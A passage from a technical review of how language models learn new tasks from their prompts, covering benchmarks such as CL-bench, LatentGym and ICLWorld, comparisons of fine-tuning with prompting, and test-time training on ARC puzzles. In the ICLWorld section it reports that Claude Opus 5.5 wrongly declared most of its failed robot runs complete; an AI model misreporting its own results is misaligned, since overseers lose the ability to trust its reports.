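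Chung and colleagues conclude that the models absorb procedures from the worked solutions. To test this, they kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with the one from the first demonstration. With 16 demonstrations, this made almost no difference. With 128, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 73.1% to 70.6% and that of Qwen3-8B from 67.0% to 65.8%. The correct solutions therefore helped somewhat, but most of Qwen3-8B's improvement did not depend on them. Between 16 and 128 demonstrations, it gained 9.4 points with the correct solutions and 8.1 points with the repeated one.

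These kinds of problem are also familiar from established benchmarks, so the demonstrations may have helped the models use methods they already knew. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the random-language tests about learning an unseen rule.

The order of the worked solutions mattered more as their number grew, unlike in classification. Chung and colleagues reordered the demonstrations so that each led gradually to the next, as measured by a separate model that represents texts as vectors. With 64 geometry demonstrations, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 75.4% to 80.8%, but with 128 the gain was only 0.2 points.

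## Do frontier models fail to find a new rule or to act on it?

GPT-5 predicted the outputs of random three-state machines almost perfectly when the prompt specified the kind of rule, and much worse when it didn't. A model may therefore score low on a new task because it never looked for a rule, or because it knew the rule and failed to use it. In tests from late 2026, the strongest agent examined could nearly always identify a rule that a user had shown it, but often failed to complete the task. In other tests, models failed before identifying the rule, although most of those tests used older models.

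### Four steps in adapting to a task

Suppose every file name in a company's folder starts with the date written backwards, and a user asks an AI agent to write a report and save it there. The agent must notice that the names follow a convention, infer what it is, retain it while writing the report, and apply it when saving the file. A mistake at any step can produce the same wrong file name.

To find out where a model fails, researchers can do one of the steps for it and see whether its score rises.

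| Step | Failure in the example | Help a researcher can give |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent ignores the old file names | A hint that there is a pattern |
| Inferring | It takes the reversed dates for serial numbers | The rule, stated in words |
| Keeping available | It works out the rule but doesn't use it an hour later | A reminder just before the rule matters |
| Carrying out | It knows the right name but cannot operate the save menu | A simpler way to act, such as typing the name as an answer |

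If stating the rule improves performance, that doesn't prove that inferring the rule was the problem, because stating it also makes it easier to notice and to look up later. Small losses can also add up without any single step looking like a serious weakness. A model with a 90% chance of getting through each of four independent steps completes only 66% of its tasks (0.9⁴).

### Tasks with long instructions

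In an early study, *When Does In-Context Learning Fall Short and Why?*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested six models on 18 tasks that take people hours to learn. The models usually received written instructions and eight demonstrations. One task was to find and classify the events mentioned in a text, for which the guideline for human annotators is 77 pages long. GPT-4 scored 33.7 F1 on this task, while the best fine-tuned model scored 73.5. F1 combines the share of reported events that are correct with the share of actual events that the model found.

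The researchers then examined a sample of GPT-4's errors on seven tasks. They attributed about 56% of these errors to a poor grasp of details in the text. For example, GPT-4 misclassified "John Deere 435" because it overlooked the word "tractor". To test this explanation, the researchers took 50 examples that GPT-4 had answered correctly and edited a few words in each to change the correct answer. GPT-4 kept its old answer in 27 of them.

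Another 29% of the errors came from misunderstanding the categories. For instance, GPT-4 labelled 87% of the "transfer money" events as "transaction". But the prompt for this task had only about 200 tokens, so it left out most of the 77 pages that explain the difference. These errors are therefore weak evidence about GPT-4's ability to learn a rule. Longer descriptions of the categories raised its score on event detection from 31.2 to 36.9 but slightly lowered it on four other tasks. More information alone was not enough for GPT-4, though newer models handle long prompts much better.

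### New knowledge in long documents

CL-bench, from February 2026, puts all the necessary material in the prompt. Its contexts average 10,400 tokens and run up to 65,000. Dou and colleagues tested ten models, which solved 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. On tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working within a simulated environment, the average was 11.8%.

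The form of the material also mattered. Qwen 3 Max did more than 25 percentage points better at applying a legal code than at giving legal advice on a complicated situation. Both tasks involve unfamiliar law, but a code states its rules one by one, while giving advice also requires working out which facts and principles matter.

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and one answer could have several. Depending on the model, 55 to 66% of the failed answers ignored something in the context, 60 to 66% misused it, and 33 to 46% broke a formatting instruction. The better models ignored context less often but misused it about as often as the others.

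These categories don't correspond neatly to the four steps. A model that ignores a rule may have failed to notice it or may have lost track of it later, and a model that misuses a rule may have misunderstood it or made a mistake applying it. Most models solved 25 to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens but only 5 to 10% of those with more than 32,000, which is some evidence that they lose track of rules. But longer contexts also tend to contain more rules. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion benchmark built from everyday material such as group chats and workout logs, found no strong link between context length and success. The best model it tested, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks.

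### How close the failures were

In one CL-bench task, GPT-5.2 used the data to calculate the correct angle at which an electron had entered a magnetic field. It still got no credit because the scoring was all-or-nothing and it missed two other requirements, which were to justify its assumption about the field's direction and to state the units of the position data.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such cases are. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of the criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by missing just one criterion in each. Counting those tasks as solved would raise the solve rate to about 37%.

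The paper's own figures don't support its description of most failures as near misses. GPT-5.1 failed about 1,470 tasks, and it missed only one criterion in 281 of them, or 19%. It missed about 7,600 criteria overall, roughly five per failed task. All-or-nothing scoring does make the models look worse than they are, but most failed answers missed more than one criterion.

Zhong and colleagues also found that at least 55% of the criteria concern local rules about how to answer, such as a required warning label or a check to perform first. The user's question alone implied only 23% of these rules, but almost all were in the context. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to list the requirements before answering, its lists covered 94% of these criteria. It could evidently find the rules when asked, so many of the original failures probably occurred because it didn't look for them or didn't keep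 track of them.

However, listing the requirements first raised the solve rate only to 26.1%. Having the model then check and repair its draft raised it to 28.1%. Since the lists were nearly complete, most of the remaining failures must have other causes, such as content errors or breaking rules the model had listed. The model had also seen sample lists from other CL-bench tasks, which may have taught it what this benchmark's graders look for. In October, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) still cited 28.1% as the best reported CL-bench result. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

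### Solving each task from scratch

In CL-bench, the user asks the model to work from a document, but *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models look for a pattern that nobody has mentioned. The models played ten games in a row, with the earlier games still in the prompt. In one version, the model had to guess a hidden number between 1 and 1,000 in each game, and the program answered each guess with "greater", "less" or "equal". The hidden number was always 592, 781 or 926.

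Claude Sonnet 4.6 began game after game with a binary search, guessing the middle of the range and then the middle of the remaining half. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often did the same. Binary search can take ten guesses, but a player who had noticed the three recurring numbers would need at most two, because if a first guess of 781 is wrong, the response shows which of the other two is correct.

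Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that starting fresh can look reasonable, since the prompt did not say that the games were related. But if the numbers were random, trying the pattern by starting with 781 instead of 500 would add only about 0.3 guesses on average. By the later games, the pattern could have saved much more than that.

Hinting at a pattern did not always help. In another version, the stated range was 365 to 10,365, but the numbers all lay between 1,400 and 2,400. At the start of the tenth game, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the earlier numbers had ranged from 1,461 to 2,278, but it did not act on this inference. It guessed 5,365, the middle of the stated range, and carried on with binary search.

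Telling models the pattern sometimes made them perform worse. In a game where the player turns one word into another through a series of allowed words, models given a useful intermediate word proposed steps that the game didn't allow. In another game, the best of several options alternated from round to round, but models told this still committed to a single option. Mittal and colleagues suggest that the models prioritized following the stated pattern over winning the game.

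Training can change some of this behaviour. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Qwen3-8B, a small model, earned a total reward of 2.2 over ten number-guessing games before this training, 3.4 after training on single games, and 5.8 after training on whole sequences of games.

In a further test, one version of the model played the early games and another took over with the same history. Giving the later games to the sequence-trained model instead of the one trained on single games raised the reward in those games by 13 to 30%. Changing which model played the early games made a difference of 1 to 17%. In this game, sequence training mostly improved how well the model used evidence and had less effect on how well it gathered evidence.

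The sequence-trained models also did better than the original model, by an average of 14%, on kinds of games that were not in their training. The larger models in the study are no longer current, so the study doesn't show whether the newest models still restart from scratch.

### A structure the model encodes but hardly uses

A model can also pick up a structure from the prompt and then fail to use it for a different purpose. Park and colleagues found that as a model reads a random walk across a hidden grid of words, its activations come to reflect the grid. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use that structure. They tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

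In the simplest test, the models had to give a valid next word in the walk. They usually succeeded when the walk was at the start of their own response and they only had to continue it. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a new response. The activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases. The main difference was that in the second case some formatting tokens and an instruction came between the walk and the answer.

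A harder test added a new rule. After the walk, the prompt included up to ten examples that each paired a word with the word two squares below it, followed by a new word to complete. If "lamp" is directly below "city" and "wing" is directly below "lamp", the answer for "city" is "wing", even if "city" and "wing" never appeared next to each other in the walk.

The open models scored at most about 40% on the smaller grid, both for this rule and for an easier one that moved down a single square. For the easier rule, 40% is not much better than guessing among the neighbours seen in the walk, which would be right about a third of the time.

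To find out why the models failed, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of every word and its coordinates. Accuracy rose substantially, to over 75% for some models on the smaller grid, so the models could often learn the rule from the examples when they were given the coordinates. The models' activations also reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. The researchers concluded that the models had learned the grid but that this knowledge was "largely inert".

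The results are consistent with the models failing to keep the structure available, but they don't fully establish it. Activations can resemble a grid on average without recording the exact position of each word. A model can also continue the walk without a map by repeating a step it has already seen. The list of coordinates may have supplied details the models never worked out, as well as making the grid easier to use.

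Models that reason in writing did better, but not reliably. Lepori and colleagues tested two Gemini 2.5 models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models answered almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so their obstacle was getting a usable map from the walk. When asked to describe the hidden structure, the models often mentioned a grid of the right size, but this test was lenient because the description did not have to place any of the words correctly. Telling the models the size of the grid and the general form of the rule improved accuracy but still left errors.

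### Stating a rule and carrying it out

Other studies from 2026 more directly compare knowing a rule with using it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B an explicit procedure for deciding whether all the numbers in a list are positive. The model only had to scan the list and change its answer to "false" at the first counterexample. The procedure helped with short and moderate lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. Because the rule is so simple, the model's failure must lie in carrying it out.

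Inferring the rule can still be the larger problem. *RuleForge* (2026) trained a model to infer a visual rule from example scenes and then write a program that produces new scenes obeying it. For familiar rules, the new scenes obeyed the rule 79% of the time when the model was given the correct rule, but only 39% when it used the rule it had inferred. For new combinations of rules, the figures were 50% and 21%, so the model often failed even with the correct rule.

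*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) found that recognising a player's strategy and producing moves that follow it are separate abilities. Models did reasonably well with rules that depend on the latest move and worse with rules that depend on a longer history.

### Following a new rule on a computer or with a robot

ICLWorld, from November 2026, tests the whole sequence with some of the newest models. Liu and colleagues designed 110 tasks for agents that operate a computer and 50 for agents that control a simulated two-armed robot. Each task has a goal and an unusual rule for reaching it. In one computer task, the agent must rewrite three messages to customers, and the rule may require title case or a lowercase first letter followed by capitals. In one robot task, the agent must load four coloured blocks into a box in a certain order.

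The researchers built all the applications themselves and recorded 630 videos of people following the rules. The agent receives the rule either as text or as a video without explanation. It uses the same kind of graphical interface in both settings. To move the robot, it looks at camera images and presses buttons that shift, turn, open or close each gripper. A program then checks whether the agent reached the goal under the right rule.

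| Model | Computer, text rule | Computer, video rule | Robot, text rule | Robot, video rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 77.3% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.5% | 28.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.2% | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

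In the control without the rule, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never succeeded more than 8% of the time. Their few successes were lucky guesses. In one task, for example, all three merged conflicting records by keeping the newer values, which happened to be the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was not tested in this control, but its 82% score on such arbitrary rules is hard to explain unless it learned from the prompt.

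The weaker models sometimes copied a video without learning its rule. On 13 easy computer tasks, the four weaker models succeeded in 85% of runs when the test situation matched the video exactly and in 46% when the items were new. When the rule was given as text, new items made almost no difference. With video, the two strongest models stayed above 85% in both cases. Their success rate also stayed nearly the same when the task moved to an application with a different layout, so they had apparently learned something more general than a series of clicks.

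To compare knowing the rule with acting on it, Liu and colleagues asked the agent a multiple-choice question about the rule after it had watched the video and before it acted. They did this for three models, on 37 computer tasks and 17 robot tasks, with three rules per task. On the computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions correctly and succeeded in 57.7% of the runs. On the robot tasks, it answered 98.0% of the questions correctly and succeeded in 19.6% of the runs. GLM-5.3-Flash answered every robot question correctly but succeeded in only 5.9% of the robot runs.

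### Does the multiple-choice test exaggerate understanding?

Choosing a rule from a list is easier than working it out, because the options can reveal what to look for. If they all concern capital letters, for instance, the model can check the capitals in the video. Liu and colleagues asked the question in a separate copy of the conversation, so the acting agent never saw the options. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have understood the rule less well during the run than its 98% score suggests.

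The comparison between text and video is better evidence, because models given the rule as text don't have to infer it from a video. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did at least as well with video as with text on both the computer and robot tasks, so inferring the rule was not their main obstacle. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, text raised success by about 9 points on the computer tasks and 8 on the robot tasks, so inference was part of its difficulty.

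*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) uses text games and has the model state the correct item or process instead of answering multiple-choice questions. On one kind of task, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B were still better at stating the answer than at carrying it out over several turns. This supports the gap seen in ICLWorld, in a setting without cameras or robot arms.

### Are the tasks simply hard?

A robot run can fail for reasons unrelated to learning a rule, such as poor control of the arms. In one example, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the order of the coloured blocks and picked up the right one first, but the block did not settle into its place in the box. After several attempts to grasp it again, the model gave up and reported that it could not correct the block's position.

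GPT-6 Astra ended 76% of its failed robot runs by giving up, which suggests that it usually recognised the failure. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly declared 56% of its failed runs complete, so judging the result from the camera images was probably part of its problem. People had completed every task through the same interface, so the tasks were possible. But no version of the robot tasks accepts any way of reaching the goal, so we cannot tell from the low robot scores how much difficulty the rule added.

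The computer tasks also vary in difficulty, which Liu and colleagues graded without regard to the rule. With text rules, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 97% of the easy tasks and 59% of the hard ones, which required a long workflow across several applications. Kimi K3's success rate fell from 64% to 5%. Much of the failure on hard tasks therefore probably comes from their length, though an agent can also lose track of the rule during a long task.

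General difficulty does not explain all of the failures, though. Of the computer tasks that GPT-6 Astra could complete under its easiest set of video rules, it failed half under at least one of the other two sets, even though the goal and starting point were the same. Some rules may require harder actions, and some results may be due to chance, but models also seem to follow a rule better when it fits their habits. In the number puzzle 2048, they followed a rule to maximise the score far more often than a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. When they had to label problems by difficulty, they were better at following a rule based on the number of examples on the screen than one based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even.

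Partial scores support the same conclusion. On medium and hard computer tasks, an agent received some credit if it applied the rule correctly but didn't finish the workflow, and on easy ones it received credit for each item it handled correctly. Only about 27% of the failed computer runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra earned any credit. In most of their failures, the checking program found no correctly completed step that involved the rule. The agents may have forgotten the rule, applied it wrongly, or got stuck before reaching that step, and the final score does not show which.

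## Does fine-tuning generalise better from the same data?

When a model fails to learn a task from examples in its prompt, a developer can fine-tune it on the same examples instead. Published comparisons differ on which method generalises better. Some used a larger model or more examples for one method, and the more careful ones tested different abilities.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the same examples and the same model for both methods, since larger models usually do better with either one. It also uses the best settings for each method. Fine-tuning can stop too early or run so long that the model overfits, and a prompt can present its demonstrations in a poor format. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues list several comparisons that fail these conditions, including one that favoured prompting but fine-tuned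 the model for only one pass through the data.

The score must also mean the same thing for both methods. Comparing the probabilities each method gives to correct outputs can mislead, because fine-tuning changes the weights while prompting changes the text before the test item. Either change can raise or lower the probabilities of right and wrong outputs alike.

Compute is harder to match. Fine-tuning uses a lot of compute at the start, while demonstrations add compute to every query, so which method uses less overall depends on how many queries the model will answer.

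### From unequal models to equal ones

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned T0, a model with 11 billion weights, on 20 to 70 examples from each of nine datasets. It reached 72.4% accuracy, while GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and the same number of examples in its prompt, reached 66.6%. Fine-tuning T0 on one dataset took about as much computation as answering 20 queries with GPT-3, and each answer from T0 then took less than a thousandth of the computation GPT-3 used.

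However, T0's developers had already fine-tuned it on many other language tasks, and it scored 66.9% on these datasets with no examples. T0 was therefore level with GPT-3 before the new fine-tuning, which added 5.5 points. Liu and colleagues also added two loss terms suited to multiple-choice scoring. Their result shows that one complete system beat another, which is useful to a developer but doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

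Other early studies found that prompting worked better, particularly on test data unlike the training examples. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, point out that one of these studies compared a prompted GPT-3 with a fine-tuned model 500 times smaller. They repeated the comparison with seven OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion weights, using 16 examples for both methods.

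The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The examples came from two standard datasets, RTE and MNLI, and the harder test came from HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For instance, "the cook thanked the waiter" has the same words as "the waiter thanked the cook" but doesn't follow from it. The inputs shift in this test, but the rule stays the same. The table gives the fine-tuned model's average accuracy on HANS minus the prompted model's, in percentage points:

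| Fine-tuned model | Prompted model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights | 30 billion | −9 | −7 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

In the first row, prompting looks better because the models compared are unequal. With equal models, fine-tuning was clearly ahead at two sizes and about level with prompting at the largest. Part of its lead comes from weak prompting, since most of the prompted models in the MNLI experiment did little better on HANS than always giving the more common answer would.

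Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning also generalises better at 30 billion weights. That conclusion seems to depend on choosing the version of the model from each training run that did best on HANS, whereas the figures in the table come from versions chosen on ordinary data. They found that 50 HANS examples were enough to choose the better version, but that is about three times as many labelled examples as the 16 the models trained on, and the prompted models didn't get these extra examples. Results for both methods also varied widely depending on which 16 examples were used.

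*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) found little average difference between prompting and fine-tuning on familiar tasks. Qwen2.5-0.5B was given 16 examples of each of six tasks, such as naming a country's capital or doubling a number. Prompting averaged 89.3%, LoRA 87.9% and full fine-tuning 86.5%. On individual tasks, there were large differences in both directions. Full fine-tuning scored 99.8% on doubling, compared with 80.6% for prompting, but 67.4% on adding seven, compared with 83.9% for prompting.

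The two methods differed much more when the researchers changed the wording of the test prompt. Prompting still scored 89%, but the score after a small gradient update to a single weight matrix fell from 88% to 48%. The update had evidently tied the task to one prompt format. Demonstrations in the prompt show the model the new format before it answers.

### Learning an invented language

On familiar tasks, either method may only be bringing out an existing skill. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this by inventing six languages, from two grammars and three sets of symbols. A small part of one grammar has three kinds of block:

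```
first:   31   or  123
second:  65   or  645
third:   987  or  87
```

One of its rules puts the first two blocks in either order and then adds the third. It allows 653187 and 123645987, but not 652187, which differs from the first string by one digit. Other rules arrange such pieces into complete strings of about 50 symbols.

The researchers tested 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, on 1 to 1,024 training strings. Each model received the same strings in its prompt or through fine-tuning, with no instructions. The researchers fine-tuned for up to 50 passes through the strings and used the best pass. For prompting, they tried up to 16 copies of the strings and used the best number, although repetition made the results worse.

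They scored the models with what they call a discriminative test, which measures whether a model gives valid new strings a higher probability than near misses. A near miss is a valid string with one symbol added, removed or replaced so that it breaks the grammar. In an invented example, suppose a model has these losses, where a lower loss means a higher probability:

| Strings | Losses |
|---|---|
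| Valid | 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 |
| Near misses | 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 |

Of the nine possible pairs of a valid string and a near miss, the valid string has the lower loss in eight, so the score, known as the AUC, is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 on average. If fine-tuning raised every loss by 0.5, the model would look worse by its loss on valid strings, but its AUC would stay the same. Loss on valid strings can also exaggerate learning, because loss on the near misses fell too as the researchers added training strings.

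The AUC removes only biases that affect all strings equally. If a model assigns low probability to certain symbols for reasons unrelated to the grammar, its AUC can still be lower. But the AUC is a much better basis for comparison than the loss.

With enough training strings, such as 512, fine-tuning brought every model's AUC above 0.99. Prompting results varied much more across models. With up to 32 strings, the average AUC was 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families but only 0.59 for Llama 3. Newer and larger models were not always better at learning from the prompt. Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B, and the 7-billion-weight Mistral model beat the 12-billion-weight one.

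In models with about 7 billion weights, fine-tuning usually beat prompting when both used the same number of strings, and its lead grew as the researchers added strings. Prompting came close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The two methods' losses on the same test strings also became less similar with more training, so the methods differed in more than how fast they learned.

The choice of symbols affected prompting more than fine-tuning. In Qwen-2.5-7B, prompting performed worst when digits or letters were replaced with tokens that rarely occur in pretraining data, although the grammar was the same. Fine-tuning can adjust how the model processes an unfamiliar token, whereas prompting relies on what the model learned about that token in pretraining.

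The study used only base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and only full fine-tuning. The researchers also did little tuning of the learning rate, so fine-tuning might do even better. They expect larger models to improve at both methods and fine-tuning to stay ahead, but they did not test this.

### When the language changes

Ghosh and colleagues also tested the trained models on languages with one to five changed rules. The first change turned the block 123 into 132. The two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language with a single change.

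This tie is weak evidence about learning unseen tasks, because neither method received any examples of the changed languages. A string with 132 in place of 123 is an error in the original language, so a model that had learned the original perfectly should give it a low probability. The data gave no indication of which rules would change. The experiment measures how much of the old language carries over to the new one, but it does not show which method would learn the new one faster from examples.

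On MNLI, by contrast, the same researchers found that fine-tuning did better than in-context learning, both on the kinds of text used in training and on other kinds. They suggest that the models may have seen the dataset in pretraining, and that the boundary between the kinds of text is unclear. Another, simpler explanation is that learning the rule for deciding whether one sentence follows from another should still help when the text moves from travel guides to fiction, because the rule stays the same, whereas changing a grammar changes the rule itself. The MNLI result therefore agrees with that of Mosbach and colleagues and doesn't contradict the tie on changed languages.

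### Drawing conclusions from new facts

Prompting did better than fine-tuning when Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested what models could infer from new facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash sets of invented facts, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked about conclusions that followed from the facts but were not stated in them.

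| Material | Example fact | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities, 3,600 training examples | Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" | Who directed it? | Prompting almost perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| 100 comparisons, each in 10 examples | Femp are more dangerous than glon | Are glon more or less dangerous than femp? | Prompting better, by a smaller margin |
| 69 syllogisms | All glon are yomp, and all troff are glon | How are troff and yomp related? | Prompting much better, fine-tuning above chance |
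| 2,200 documents about 110 invented categories | Dogs are mammals, and mammals are warm-blooded (in nonsense words) | Reversals and combinations of facts | Prompting moderately better |
| The same documents, for categories with only one stated fact | A category's parent category | Everything that follows from it | Hard for both |

For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only a random eighth of the documents, because longer prompts made the model perform worse. The documents repeated many facts, but prompting still didn't give the model more data than fine-tuning did.

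The fine-tuned model scored near zero on the celebrity reversals, where guessing among the four names offered would give 25%. It did worse than chance because it had learned which names tend to come at the end of a sentence. Some celebrities appeared in training with the description first and the name second, and the model always preferred those names, whatever the question.

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" adjusts the weights to make "Aristotle" more probable after "Plato taught". It doesn't necessarily make "Plato" more probable after "Aristotle's teacher was", because the model was never trained to make that prediction. When the original sentence is in the prompt, the model can draw on it while answering the new question. The researchers tested this by adding a retrieval system that always put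 the relevant training text back into the context, and performance improved on many such questions.

Prompting didn't always have the advantage. Its accuracy fell considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, which resembles the effect of rare tokens on the invented languages. Prompting also did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms, in a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. Fine-tuning did better than chance at reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure. For example, if the training data include the facts that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact gives the model another way to associate eagles with birds.

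### Adding the conclusions to the training data

Since the model could draw these conclusions from a prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had a model write them out and added them to the fine-tuning data. In one version, the model rephrased and reversed each sentence separately. In another, it read the whole dataset and listed what followed from each document. Fine-tuning on the expanded data did much better than ordinary fine-tuning and often better than prompting.

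With this remedy, much of the reasoning happens before the test, and the added sentences can include the test answers. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) examined whether the remedy also teaches a model to reason about other facts. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two invented bodies of knowledge, with 7,140 documents each, and added conclusions for only one. On the other, the remedy did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

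Using reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in writing worked better. Rewarded for correct answers, the model learned to recall relevant facts and combine them before answering. On syllogisms, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. The improvement also carried over to the body of knowledge that the reinforcement learning had not covered.

Pure reversals remained difficult. When asked which celebrity swam with the Kraken, the reasoning model could not go directly from the description to the name, so it listed names from memory and recalled the description for each, as it had learned them, until one matched. This sometimes worked, whereas ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts. The reasoning model's accuracy was still well below that of prompting.

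### Why the results can all be right

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, derive a formula that applies to both methods. It measures the average improvement in a model's predictions over having no examples, in bits per query:

$$\text{gain} = \text{information stored} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

Stored information is what the prompt or the changed weights retain about the answer. Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, such as which labels are possible. Decoding loss is how much worse the model's prediction is than the best one the stored information allows.

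A prompt that fits in the context window keeps all the examples, so the only possible loss is decoding loss, where the model fails to use information it has. With the invented languages, the prompt contained all the training strings, but most models did not make full use of them. Fine-tuning can also lose the information itself. With the celebrities, the Kraken example suggests that the model mainly failed to use what it had learned, because it could recall the right description once it had produced the right name.

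The studies therefore measure three different abilities. Fine-tuning does better at fitting the pattern behind many similar strings, because it can adjust the model repeatedly until it predicts them well. Prompting does better at drawing a new conclusion from a stated fact, because the fact remains in the prompt as written. When the test data shift, which method does better depends on whether the rule stays the same.

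The first of these abilities bears most directly on unseen tasks. In the language experiment, the rule is new and the model has to infer it from examples. The celebrity questions involve new facts but a familiar operation, since any capable model can already reverse a statement. Sentence pairs from HANS are a new kind of input for a familiar task.

Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test using an invented operation on formulas that looks like taking a derivative but follows different rules. For instance, it turns 3x² into 5x⁴ by adding the exponent to the coefficient and then adding two to the exponent. The model saw some combinations of the rules and had to apply others. Prompting generally did better than fine-tuning with few examples, but it changed little as their number grew, while fine-tuning improved steadily. The score measured how much of the answer's text matched the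 correct answer, so a high score doesn't guarantee a correct formula.

This fits the language experiment, where fine-tuning's lead also grew with the number of examples. A developer with hundreds of examples of a new rule has good reason to fine-tune. With only a handful, as is usual in test-time training, the choice depends more on the model and the task.

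## When do weight updates at test time succeed where the prompt fails?

A user with a new task often has only two or three examples of it. Test-time training turns these examples into practice problems and briefly trains the model on them before it answers the query. In theory, this helps most when a task differs from the model's training in a way that a longer prompt cannot correct. It has worked well on abstract puzzles and unfamiliar phone apps, but some of the strongest systems of late 2026 rely on notes instead of weight updates.

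### Practising on the demonstrations

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) develops its version of the method on ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each ARC puzzle has two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and gets no credit for a partly correct answer. The researchers had first fine-tuned their models on synthetic puzzles, so "unseen" here means a new puzzle in a familiar format.

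Suppose a puzzle has three demonstrations, A, B and C, in which coloured squares fall to the bottom of the grid. The method then has five steps:

1. Hold out each demonstration in turn. The model sees A and B and must produce the output of C, then sees A and C and must produce the output of B, and so on. This gives three practice problems with known answers, or six if each also appears with its two demonstrations in reverse order.
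2. Transform the problems. After a quarter turn, the squares fall sideways, but all the grids in the problem still follow one rule. The eight rotations and reflections of a square turn six problems into 48, and five colour schemes turn these into 240. The researchers used at most 250 per puzzle.
3. Train a new LoRA adapter on these problems for a few gradient steps. The loss covers the held-out output and the outputs of the demonstrations in the prompt, except the first, which nobody could predict without having seen an example.
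4. Put all three demonstrations and the test grid in the prompt and predict with the adapter. The model does this for several transformed copies of the puzzle, and a program reverses the transformations and picks the two most popular answers in a two-stage vote.
5. Discard the adapter, so that the next puzzle starts from the original weights.

The demonstrations serve as both training data and the prompt, so the method adds to in-context learning by training the model to apply one particular rule from context.

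### What each step contributed

Akyürek and colleagues tested versions of the method on 80 puzzles, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights:

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| No transformations | 13 |
| Training on single pairs, with no demonstrations in the practice prompts | 18 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| No loss on the demonstrations in the prompt | 26 |

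(The paper prints 5, 26 and 29 as percentages, but its other figures only make sense if these three are counts of puzzles.) The transformations mattered most, and they depend on human knowledge that a rotated ARC puzzle is still valid. Similar knowledge is available for few other tasks.

Test-time weight updates and voting together raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights from 18.3% to 47.1% on the full set of 400 public puzzles. Combined with another team's model and a system that writes programs, the method reached 61.9%, about the same as the average person's 60.2%. It scored 47.5% on a hidden set. The researchers chose their training settings using 80 of the public puzzles, which may have inflated the public score slightly.

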